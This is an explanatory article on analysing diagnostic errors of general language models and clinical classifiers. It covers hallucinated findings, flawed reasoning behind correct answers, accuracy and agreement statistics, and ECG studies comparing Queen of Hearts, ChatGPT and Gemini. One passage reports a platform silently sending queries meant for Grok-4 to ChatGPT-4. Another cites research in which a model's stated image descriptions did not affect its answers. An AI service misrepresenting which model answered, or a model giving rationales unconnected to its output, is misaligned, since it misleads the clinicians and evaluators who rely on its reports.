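# Error analysis of large language models and specialised clinical models: kinds of diagnostic mistake and how to attribute them

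## General language models, specialised clinical models and the errors each can make

Error analysis is the study of how, rather than how often, a diagnostic system goes wrong. An evaluator collects the cases in which the system's answer differs from the reference standard (the answer counted as correct, such as an angiogram result or a panel's label), sorts them by kind, and looks for a cause behind each kind. This is harder when comparing two systems that produce different kinds of output for the same cases. A large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini answers a diagnostic question in sentences, while a program that detects one disease on one type of scan may output a single number. Both can be wrong about the same patient, but the evaluator has a written account to examine only from the language model.

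### How each model produces a diagnosis

A general model is a large language model built for all purposes. Its input is text, such as a case history or a list of laboratory values, sometimes with an image, such as a photograph of a rash. It generates its reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the input and the reply so far. If there is an image, an encoder first converts it into a series of numerical vectors, and a small network called a projector maps those into the space in which the model represents words. The language model then processes the image and text together.

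*ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this sort for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One encoder takes the tracing as an image, another takes the raw signal, and the language model writes six steps of reasoning, a short summary and a diagnosis. The basic procedure does not tie individual sentences to parts of the tracing. Any report of a heart attack is likely to mention raised ST segments, so a model can generate that phrase from the surrounding words alone. When Jin and colleagues tested existing models, including the general model GPT-5.1 and the medical model MedGemma, the ECG readings had the right structure and vocabulary but contained many hallucinated statements. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of good ECG interpretations in the training data.

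A specialised model is a model or product built for clinical use. There are three quite different kinds: task-specific classifiers, supervised text or table models, and medical language-model tools.

A task-specific classifier takes one type of input and returns a score for each condition on a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until the scores fit the labels. *LLM is Not All You Need* (Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay, 2026) used one for chest images, with five entries on its list: bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia, coronavirus, tuberculosis and normal lung. If an image shows a lung with a tumour, such a classifier can still only assign it to one of these five. To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose an operating point, the cut-off above which the score counts as positive.

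A supervised text or table model also learns from labelled examples, but it takes clinical notes or rows of values and returns a label. For diabetes, Raval and colleagues trained models to label patients "diabetic" or "non-diabetic" from eight values, including glucose, body-mass index and age. Errors can also start in the data. Many patients had a recorded glucose, blood pressure or body-mass index of zero, which is physiologically implausible and probably marked a missing measurement. The researchers replaced these zeros with the median. Otherwise, a wrong label caused by a false zero would have looked the same as one caused by the model giving age too much weight.

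A medical language-model tool returns prose, as a general model does, but its makers build it for clinicians and often connect it to a library of medical literature. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and gives them to the language model with the question, so that the answer can draw on them and link to them. OpenEvidence, a platform free to US health professionals, works this way and attaches citation links to its answers, according to Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*. Wolters Kluwer (2025) says its own product, UpToDate Expert AI, draws solely on the company's clinical content and shows the source, assumptions and step-by-step rationale behind each answer. If this description is accurate, an evaluator can inspect more than a general model provides by default,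 including the passage behind a mistaken recommendation.

### What the output lets an evaluator see

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier returns 0.8 for pneumonia and the patient does not have pneumonia. The evaluator can record a false positive, a condition reported when it is absent according to the reference standard, but very little else. The score does not describe findings, such as a white patch in the left lower lobe, so it cannot include an invented one. A general model that misdiagnoses the same patient will usually write a paragraph describing several findings, and the evaluator can check each one against the X-ray.

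Because the classifier outputs only a number, its count of hallucinated findings (findings that a model states but that are not in the image, signal or record it was given) will be zero however bad it is. Its counts of misquoted guidelines and of relevant features left out of a description will also be zero. A comparison that reports hallucinated findings only in the general model's answers has therefore measured a difference in output format. This problem mostly goes away for medical tools that write prose, since an evaluator can check their output and the general model's for the same faults.

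A general model's output format depends on its instructions. In the diabetes task, Raval and colleagues turned each patient's row of values into a description in words, instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a medical data analyst and return one probability, and applied a threshold of 0.5. This makes the general model's scores easy to compare with those of the table model, but neither output includes a rationale that could be used for error analysis. An evaluator can ask for both a probability and a rationale, but asking for the rationale may change the answer.

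People often confuse false positives with hallucinated findings, but it is more useful to separate them. An answer is a false positive if it reports a disease that is absent according to the reference standard, while a finding is hallucinated if the model describes something its input does not support. A model may invent a finding and still reach the correct diagnosis, or describe an image faithfully and still report a disease that is absent. It may also invent a reassuring finding, such as a normal earlier scan that nobody supplied, and so miss a disease that is present. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, follow a classification that counts false positives, false negatives (conditions missed when they are present) and wrong measurements all as hallucinations. By that definition a classifier that misses a tumour has hallucinated, so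 the word no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other errors.

Invention is clearest when the input is blank. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, a 2025 study of Italian clinical questions, researchers replaced the ECG in a question about a heart attack with a blank placeholder, and several models still described ECG findings. Errors on ordinary images are harder to classify. *Med-StepBench* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, defines a "phantom lesion" as normal tracer uptake or an imaging artefact that the model reports as disease. A rater could fairly call this a misinterpretation, because something is on the scan at that spot, but the lesion itself is absent, so the error meets the definition of a hallucinated finding. The benchmark has a separate category for a real structure placed in the wrong region. Another category, "reasoning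 hallucination", involves no invented finding despite its name. The model identifies the key features correctly but draws a conclusion they do not support.

### Right diagnosis, wrong reason

Once a model gives reasons, an evaluator can mark them separately from the answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, using 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, to describe the image, give the relevant medical knowledge and explain its reasoning for choosing an answer. Physicians then marked each of the three sections. The model chose correctly in 81.6% of the quizzes, but 35.5% of those correct answers had a flaw in at least one section. Image descriptions were flawed most often, in 27.2% of correct answers, compared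 with 12.4% for reasoning and 8.9% for knowledge. In one quiz the model correctly named malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. GPT-4V and these percentages are long out of date, but evaluators still mark reasoning separately. *ClinHallu* (2026), for example, marks every final answer for correctness and every reasoning step for hallucination.

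*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did not find such a gap. It scored diagnoses and reasoning for 3,033 pairings of a case with one of ten models, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, which seems too strong. A model that chose a diagnosis from a superficial cue and then wrote a fitting justification would also score well on both when the diagnosis was right and badly on both when it was wrong. Evaluating only the final answer can also miss errors made earlier. *VeriDx* (2026) gave models information step by step, as happens in a clinic, and found many with acceptable final answers whose intermediate lists of possible diagnoses grew too long and failed to narrow when new evidence came in.

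A model's written reason may also have played no part in producing its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave three versions of a small vision-language model medical questions with the right image and then with a randomly chosen one. In 38 to 43% of responses, the model made a claim about what the image showed but gave the same answer when the image changed. Some of those answers may have been legitimate, since two different scans can both show a normal liver. Even so, an evaluator who reads "the liver is normal in size and density" cannot assume that the image affected the answer.

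### A worked example: the 5 mm nodule

A hypothetical 45-year-old patient has never smoked and has no family history of lung cancer. A chest CT after a car accident shows one solid, smooth-edged 5 mm nodule in a lower lobe. *Guidelines for Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Detected on CT Images* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017) sets out the Fleischner Society's rules for nodules found by chance. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them as a table of sizes and risks. The guideline advises no routine follow-up for a single solid nodule under 6 mm in a low-risk patient.

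A general model recommends a routine follow-up scan, which is wrong. It could have got there in several ways.

| Source of the error | What the model writes | Rule it applies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread size | One solid nodule, 7 mm | 2017 edition: single nodule of 6–8 mm, low risk | CT at 6–12 months |
| Hallucinated finding | Two solid nodules, 5 mm and 7 mm | 2017 edition: several nodules, at least one of 6 mm or more | CT at 3–6 months |
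| Guideline-application error | One solid nodule, 5 mm | 2005 edition: nodule of 4–6 mm | CT at 12 months |
| Unknown (classifier) | Nothing; it returns 0.8 | None visible | Follow-up, because 0.8 is above the cut-off |

Using the outdated rule is a realistic error, because many older texts still include it. The 2005 edition advised a scan at 12 months for nodules of 4 to 6 mm, as Massachusetts General Hospital's *Radiology Rounds* (2017) noted when the threshold rose.

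If the marking scheme records only whether follow-up was recommended, every row of the table counts as the same error. Recording the interval helps a little, but a scan at 12 months fits both the misread size and the old rule. The written findings do distinguish the rows, which matters because better image reading might correct the 7 mm measurement but would not correct the use of the 2005 rule. However, the text shows only where the stated argument fails. Finding out what produced the recommendation requires an experiment, such as supplying the correct size in words and seeing whether the answer changes.

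Whether an error affects the score depends on the details of the case. If the invented second nodule measured 4 mm, no routine follow-up would be needed under the guideline, so the model's answer would still be correct and the score would not reveal the hallucinated finding. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that mistakenly measures the nodule at 7 mm and places the threshold at 8 mm will recommend no follow-up and get full marks.

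The classifier in the bottom row may have made an error similar to any of these. Perhaps a blood vessel raised its score as a second nodule would. An evaluator cannot identify the error from the score of 0.8 alone. A table model that receives "5 mm, one nodule, low risk" as typed values cannot misread an image or add a nodule, so the likely source of its error is what it learned, for instance from the records of doctors who were still following the 2005 edition.

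Even this simple case takes some care to mark. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, agrees that such a patient needs no surveillance but considers a scan at 12 months reasonable if doctor and patient decide on it together. A model that offers the scan as an option has therefore arguably made no mistake.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

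Most comparisons begin with a few standard measures. For example, a model might be tested on 200 patients, 50 with a disease and 150 without. If it flags 40 of the 50 and 15 of the 150, it has 40 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 15 false positives (FP) and 135 true negatives (TN).

Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears, is TN / (TN + FP) = 135/150 = 0.90. Lowering the operating point raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, and lowers specificity or leaves it unchanged, so either figure alone is not very informative.

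F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease (here 40/55, or 0.73). The formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80/105 = 0.76. It leaves out true negatives, so correctly clearing another thousand healthy patients would not change F1. For tasks with many conditions, Raval and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for each condition, weighted by its number of cases. In their mental-health data, the most common category had 627 of the 1,998 cases and the rarest had 21. With weights like those, a model could miss every case in the rarest category and lose only about one percentage point of its average F1.

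The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures performance without requiring a fixed operating point. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.2. The diseased patient scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If a general model only writes "pneumonia", its answers give only one point on the plot instead of a curve, which is a reason to ask it for a probability.

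Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Error analysis depends on it because people have to decide whether a given sentence counts as, say, a hallucinated finding. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each category. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 errors and each labels half of the errors hallucinations, chance alone would yield 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If they still agree on 80 but each labels only 10 errors hallucinations, with no overlap between the two sets of 10, chance would yield 82% agreement and kappa drops to −0.11.

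Milder versions of this occur in real studies. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare pairs of AI answers on five qualities. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74 to 77% of the time, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer. The paper calls the higher values "moderate to high", which overstates the agreement. In the GPT-4V study, Jin and colleagues had additional physicians mark 34 of the quizzes. Kappa was 0.70 for flaws in reasoning, 0.56 for flaws in knowledge and 0.47 for flaws in the description of the image, where the raters had found the most mistakes.

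## Comparing errors on the same cases: inputs, thresholds and paired counts

A model's error counts depend heavily on the patients in the test. Queen of Hearts, a task-specific classifier from the company Powerful Medical, reads ECGs for signs of a blocked coronary artery. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested it on 36 ECGs, and it detected 23 of the 24 blockages, or 96%. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, ran it on 24,511 chest-pain patients from Swedish emergency departments, where it detected 243 of 467 blockages, or 52%. Much of the gap probably comes from the patients, because Swedish ambulance crews take people with an obvious heart attack straight to specialist care, which leaves the emergency departments with less typical cases. Comparing the 96%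 with another model's score from a different hospital would therefore show very little about which model reads ECGs better.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Running both models on the same patients solves that problem but can still favour a model trained on data from the same source. Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026), in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, trained image classifiers to separate normal from abnormal ECGs, using 80% of a collection from one Chinese hospital. They tested the classifiers on 1,488 other ECGs from the same collection, and gave the same images to GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any examples. The classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, while the general models stayed around 0.5, which is chance. On a second public collection, the classifiers dropped to 0.85 or 0.86. The study did not test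 the general models on that collection, so it offers no comparison on ECGs from a source that was new to every model, though a gap this large would probably have remained.

Both models also need the same information about each patient. A radiology-report study in the next section shows how unequal inputs can make a result hard to interpret. Equal treatment is harder to define for prompts, because the same wording may suit some models better than others. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) gave 70 ECGs to six general models and to two small language models that other developers had trained on ECGs. All the models received the same long, step-by-step prompt. With it, the better ECG model, PULSE-7B, had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 64.4%, compared with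 61.8% for the best general model, ChatGPT-5. A one-line prompt raised PULSE-7B's balanced accuracy to 69.2%. This 4.8-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but it was larger than PULSE-7B's original 2.6-point lead over ChatGPT-5.

Evaluators should state the exact version of each model, though this can be hard to establish. Soubh and colleagues planned to include Grok-4, which they accessed through another company's platform. They dropped it when the platform disclosed that it had been silently sending some of the queries to ChatGPT-4. Evaluators should also run general models several times, because the same question can produce different answers.

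Evaluators should fix the cut-off before they see the results, because a researcher who picks it afterwards can make the same network appear to raise few false alarms or to miss few occlusions. The review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* lists two published cut-offs for an early version of Queen of Hearts, 0.1106 and 0.5995, while Lindow and colleagues used a default of 0.5. In their counts, the network detected 243 occlusions and raised 237 false alarms at 0.5. At 0.1 it would have detected 284 and raised 585, or about eight and a half extra false alarms for each extra occlusion.

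### The exact McNemar test

When two models have read the same cases, only the discordant cases, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, offer evidence about which model is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only these cases. If the models were equally good, each discordant case would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the test calculates the probability that tossing a fair coin once per discordant case would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

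With n discordant cases, of which the less successful model won m, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k cases from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Suppose two models read 100 X-rays and differ on eight, with seven going to model A and one to model B. Then p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.07. The other 92 X-rays do not enter the calculation.

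The test needs at least six discordant cases to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If all the discordant cases favour the same model, five give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. A non-significant result in a small study may therefore mean only that there were too few cases to reveal a difference.

### Queen of Hearts, ChatGPT, Gemini and physicians

Akar and colleagues used 36 ECGs that another team had published in 2013 with a study of physicians' accuracy. All came from patients referred for emergency coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The angiogram, which was the reference standard, showed an acute occlusion (a blocked artery, or one with reduced flow) in 24 patients and none in the other 12.

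Five emergency medicine specialists, five residents, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read the ECGs on 5 and 6 February 2026. All of them received the same scenario, a patient at moderate risk of an acute coronary syndrome, with no age, sex or symptoms given. The general models had to summarise the ECG findings, answer yes or no, and state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Each model read every ECG five times, in separate chats. Queen of Hearts read each ECG once, since it always gives the same output for the same image. For the main analysis, the researchers used a majority vote to get one answer per ECG from each general model and each group of physicians.

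| Reader | Occlusions caught (of 24) | Occlusions missed | False alarms (of 12) | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 1 | 4 | 86.1% | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 66.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 10 | 6 | 55.6% | 0.62 |
| Specialists | 16 | 8 | 1 | 75.0% | – |
| Residents | 15 | 9 | 6 | 58.3% | – |

The physicians and general models were asked about an occlusion "causing a STEMI", a heart attack with a raised ST segment on the ECG, but the reference standard included any occlusion found on the angiogram, with or without that sign. Queen of Hearts is designed to detect both kinds. According to research that Akar and colleagues cite, the standard ST-elevation criteria detect only about 43% of occlusions. A reader who suspected an occlusion but saw no ST elevation could reasonably have answered no, which would have been recorded as a miss. Some of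 ChatGPT's 11 misses may therefore be due to the wording, but the counts don't show how many.

Akar and colleagues report p-values for the paired comparisons but not the discordant counts in their main tables. For the network against ChatGPT, the p-values are 0.006 for sensitivity, 0.375 for specificity and 0.144 for accuracy. The counts that follow are a reconstruction from these p-values, not a published result.

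ChatGPT missed 11 occlusions and the network missed one. If ChatGPT also missed that one, the split is 10 to 0 and p = 2/1,024 = 0.002. If ChatGPT caught it, the split is 11 to 1 and p = 2 × (1 + 12) / 4,096 = 0.006, which matches the published value. For the 12 patients without an occlusion, the possible splits are 3 to 0 in ChatGPT's favour, with p = 0.25, and 4 to 1, with p = 0.375. Only the 4 to 1 split matches the published value. Across both groups, the network alone was right in 12 cases and ChatGPT alone in 5, which gives p = 0.1435, in line with the published 0.144.

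| Reconstructed counts | Both right | Only the network right | Only ChatGPT right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 occlusions | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 without occlusion | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

On this reconstruction, both misread none of the same ECGs. With so few errors, two unrelated readers would show no overlap about 36% of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that they fail for different reasons or would work well together. The same arithmetic applied to the other comparisons suggests that Gemini and the majority of both physician groups also missed the one occlusion that the network missed, and that only ChatGPT caught it.

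The p-value for accuracy also hides opposite results for the two kinds of error. The network was much better at catching occlusions but, in this sample, worse at clearing patients without them. These differences partly cancel in overall accuracy, which gives a missed heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary angiogram.

Part of the difference in the counts arises because ChatGPT diagnosed occlusion less readily than the network did. A fairer comparison would raise the network's cut-off just enough to leave one false alarm, the same number as ChatGPT. Pairing each of the 24 patients who had an occlusion with each of the 12 who did not gives 288 pairs, and the network's published AUC of 0.962 means it ranked about 11 of them in the wrong order. If no scores tie, each occlusion missed at the higher cut-off would score below at least two patients without one, and so account for at least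 two of the 11 wrong pairs. The network would therefore miss at most five occlusions and catch at least 19 of the 24, compared with ChatGPT's 13. The choice of cut-off does not fully explain the network's lead, although the difference in AUC between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

### Repeatability and confidence

Akar and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, to measure agreement among each model's five runs. ChatGPT scored 0.49 and Gemini 0.24. The five specialists scored 0.40 and the residents 0.09, so the general models were about as consistent across runs as the doctors were with each other.

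A model can give consistent answers without being accurate. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, had five general models read 13 ECGs five times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with a mean kappa of 0.73, but the least accurate, at 52.3%. ERNIE 5.0 was the most accurate, at 64.9%, although its runs agreed barely more than chance (mean kappa 0.03). In an extreme case, Mercor (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, tested several models on one normal ECG. Claude Opus 4.8 reported ST elevation on all five runs, so checking for repeatability would not have caught the error.

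Counting repeated runs as separate cases is a statistical mistake, because the McNemar test assumes independent cases and five readings of one ECG still come from one patient. In the comparison of false alarms, counting all five runs would turn the 4-to-1 split into 20 to 5 if every run gave the same answer as the majority. The p-value would fall from 0.375 to 0.004 with no new patients. Stelling and colleagues declined to run such tests on their data for this reason, and Akar and colleagues avoided the problem by taking a majority vote.

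A majority vote has its own drawback, since it doesn't measure the accuracy a user gets from a single query. In *Benchmarking General Purpose Artificial Intelligence for Accessory Pathway Localisation on 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, researchers asked two general models to locate an abnormal electrical connection in the heart. ChatGPT 5 Thinking was right in 19.0% of individual runs, but its majority answer was right for only 7 of 49 ECGs (14%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 12.2% of runs, and its majority answer was right for 2 of 49 ECGs (4%). Voting removes occasional errors when a model is usually right about a case, but it also removes lucky correct answers when the model is usually wrong.

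Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the study by Akar and colleagues, Gemini's median confidence was 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong. ChatGPT stated lower confidence, with a mean of 75.1% for right answers and 72.7% for wrong ones. This 2.4-point difference is statistically detectable but too small to help a doctor decide which answers to check.

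The researchers summarised calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an occlusion, 0 for none). A yes at 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Gemini's majority answers were right 55.6% of the time. A model with that accuracy that was always 95% confident would score about 0.40, and Gemini scored 0.400. ChatGPT scored 0.230. Akar and colleagues compare these figures with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. But because two-thirds of the patients had an occlusion, answering 67% for every ECG would have scored 0.222, better than either model. This is a demanding comparison because the models had no access to that proportion, but it shows that ChatGPT's stated confidence added little.

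### Weighing misses against false alarms

Two-thirds of the patients in the study had an occlusion. In most places where a doctor might use such a tool the proportion is far lower, and false alarms then matter more because there are more people to raise them about. If 10% of patients have an occlusion, then among 1,000 patients there are 100 with one and 900 without. Applying the study's error rates gives these totals:

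| Per 1,000 patients, 10% with an occlusion | Missed occlusions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 100 × 1/24 ≈ 4 | 900 × 4/12 = 300 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 100 × 11/24 ≈ 46 | 900 × 1/12 = 75 |

Choosing the network would prevent about 42 misses but cause 225 extra false alarms, or about 5.4 for each miss prevented. The network is therefore preferable if one missed occlusion is worse than about 5.4 false alarms. A miss can delay the reopening of an artery while heart muscle dies, whereas a false alarm may call out a catheterisation team and put a patient through an unnecessary invasive procedure. Many cardiologists would probably accept more than five false alarms to avoid one miss, but the acceptable ratio is a judgement about harm and can't be calculated from the data.

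The break-even ratio falls sharply as prevalence rises. It equals 0.6 × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, where 0.6 is the difference in false-alarm rates (0.25) divided by the difference in sensitivity (0.417). At the study's prevalence of 67%, the ratio is 0.3, so the network would be the better choice even if a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss. At the 1.9% prevalence that Lindow and colleagues found in Swedish emergency departments, the ratio is about 31, so the network would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 31 times as bad as a false alarm.

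The false-alarm estimates rest on only 12 patients without an occlusion. The 95% confidence interval for the network's specificity is 34.9% to 90.1%, or between 89 and 586 false alarms in the example. ChatGPT's interval is 61.5% to 99.8%, or between 2 and 347 false alarms. These ranges overlap too much to show which of the two raises more false alarms. The break-even ratio would be 1.8 if the network had raised two false alarms instead of four, and 9 if it had raised six.

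Larger samples suggest the opposite. In *Specificity of the Occlusion Myocardial Infarction-Trained PMcardio "Queen of Hearts" AI-ECG*, Bennar, Garin and colleagues (2026) collected ECGs from 242 patients who had no occlusion but had inflammation of the heart or its lining, which can look like a heart attack on an ECG. The network raised 12 false alarms, a specificity of 95.0%. Powerful Medical, which makes the network, published a summary of the study under the same title (2026) that gives the specificity of each general model: 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 62.4% for ChatGPT 5.2 and 26.9% for Gemini 3. ChatGPT's rate corresponds to about 91 false alarms. With these rates and the sensitivities from the 36 ECGs, the network would make fewer errors of both kinds, with no trade-off between them.

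The type of patient probably explains much of the disagreement. In the network's original validation, Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model*, found a specificity of 94.2% for patients without ST elevation and 68.7% for those with it. Akar and colleagues' 12 patients had all looked ill enough to need emergency angiography, and the researchers note that conditions that mimic a STEMI were common in this group. Their specificity of 66.7% is close to Herman and colleagues' figure for patients with ST elevation. A hospital would need the specificity for its own mix of patients, because neither 67% nor 95% applies to every group.

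ChatGPT's low false-alarm rate doesn't hold across studies either. *Accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in diagnosing STEMI from 12-Lead ECGs* (Kokulu, Akay and Sert, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 117 patients with a STEMI and 117 with chest pain from other causes. GPT-5 caught 85.5% of the STEMIs and raised false alarms for 45.6% of the other patients. *Artificial intelligence versus human expertise* (Silwanis, Eder and colleagues, 2025) studied 97 patients after cardiac arrest. ChatGPT flagged every complete occlusion but cleared almost nobody. The description "ChatGPT misses heart attacks but rarely raises false alarms" would fit the 36 ECGs but be wrong about all three of these other groups.

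Some false alarms are also closer to correct than others. Of the 237 that the network raised in the Swedish data, 133 were in patients who had a heart attack but not a fully blocked artery. Such patients may still need an angiogram, though usually less urgently. Weighting all false alarms equally therefore overstates the harm of these.

### ECG Buddy and a cut-off that could not help

A larger but less careful comparison appeared a year earlier. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ECG Buddy, a commercial ECG classifier, on 928 images from a public collection in Pakistan. Of these, 239 are labelled as heart attacks, and the other 689 come from healthy people, patients with abnormal heartbeats and patients with a previous heart attack.

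| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG Buddy (STEMI score) | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 76.2% | 65.9% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 6.2% | 29.6% | 0.52 |

Gemini's sensitivity is slightly higher than ECG Buddy's, but its specificity is only 0.062. The general models had to choose one of five levels of confidence, the highest being "definite", and Lee and colleagues used the Youden index to decide which levels counted as a yes. The index is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The usual procedure is to choose the cut-off with the highest index. For Gemini that was "definite", with an index of 0.971 + 0.062 − 1 = 0.033.

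The procedure returns a best cut-off even when all of them are bad. Gemini's percentages imply that it answered "definite" for 878 of the 928 images, including 646 of the 689 without a current heart attack. "Definite" was already the strictest level, and counting "probable" as a yes too could only have added false alarms. The only stricter rule would have been never to diagnose a heart attack, which has an index of 0. That rule would have been right for 74% of the images, a higher accuracy than either general model achieved.

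The Youden index also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, regardless of how much harm a miss or a false alarm does or how rare the disease is. Lee and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same images on which they reported the results, which tends to inflate every model's performance. ECG Buddy's AUC was 0.99, so this could have inflated its performance only slightly.

The collection has no angiograms, blood tests or details of which part of the heart was affected, so nobody can check a disputed label against stronger evidence. This matters most for the 172 images from patients with a past heart attack. An old heart attack often leaves abnormal Q waves, which the prompt listed among the signs that make a heart attack probable, so a model could follow the prompt correctly on these images and still get a false positive. These images don't explain all of Gemini's false positives,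 however. Gemini cleared only 43 images, so even if all 43 belonged to healthy people, it diagnosed a definite heart attack in at least 241 of the 284 healthy controls.

The study's author affiliations include ARPI Inc, which makes ECG Buddy. This doesn't prove bias, and other researchers have found the same broad gap between classifiers and general models. Still, a score of 97% on a single public collection should be independently replicated. Part of that score may come from shortcuts, which are cues in the images that predict the label without being evidence of disease.

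### What an audit of equal groups can estimate

Lee and colleagues also had an emergency physician and a cardiologist judge the general models' explanations. For GPT-4o, they randomly drew 10 cases each from the true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Gemini had only 7 false negatives, so its sample was 37 cases. The reviewers judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations completely incorrect (58%) and 20 of Gemini's 37 (54%).

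Sampling in equal groups is a sensible way to study each kind of answer, because a simple random sample of 37 would probably have contained none of Gemini's rare false negatives. But the pooled 54% does not estimate how often Gemini's explanations are bad, because false positives were 70% of Gemini's answers but only 27% of the sample, and false negatives were less than 1% of its answers but 19% of the sample.

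To estimate the overall rate, an evaluator has to weight the share of bad explanations in each group by the group's true size. If the 20 bad explanations were those for all 10 false positives and all 10 true positives, the overall rate would be (646 + 232) / 928, or 95%. If they were those for all 7 false negatives, all 10 true negatives and 3 of the true positives, it would be 13%. The second pattern is unlikely, since it would require a good explanation for every false positive, but the pooled figure would be the same in both cases. Akar and colleagues nevertheless quote the 54% and 58% as if they described all the models' answers.

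### Newer general models

Several groups have tested models newer than GPT-4o, and on the whole these still read ECGs badly. In *CardioBench*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 13 kinds of cardiology task. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 62.55 out of 100. The average score across the seven models was highest for organising a patient's test reports into a record (86.38) and lowest for reading ECG images (17.25).

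Scores on ECG tasks look better when most of the right answers are "normal" or "no". Soubh and colleagues asked nine questions about each of 70 ECGs. ChatGPT-5 answered 78.3% of them correctly, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 79%. None of the six general models in the study found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, a common and dangerous irregular rhythm. The five models that Stelling and colleagues tested, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 52.3% and 64.9%, below the 75.6% from always giving the most common answer. They did worst on the ST segment and T wave, the parts of the tracing that matter most for diagnosing a heart attack.

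The same imbalance can reverse a ranking. Soubh and colleagues' McNemar test of ChatGPT-5 against PULSE-7B gave an odds ratio of 2. The accuracy figures show that this favoured ChatGPT-5, so there were about two answers that only ChatGPT-5 got right for every one that only PULSE-7B got right. PULSE-7B still had the higher balanced accuracy because it found more of the abnormalities, although it also raised more false alarms on the far more numerous normal findings. The 630 answers tested came from only 70 patients, so the p-value of 0.001 probably overstates the evidence.

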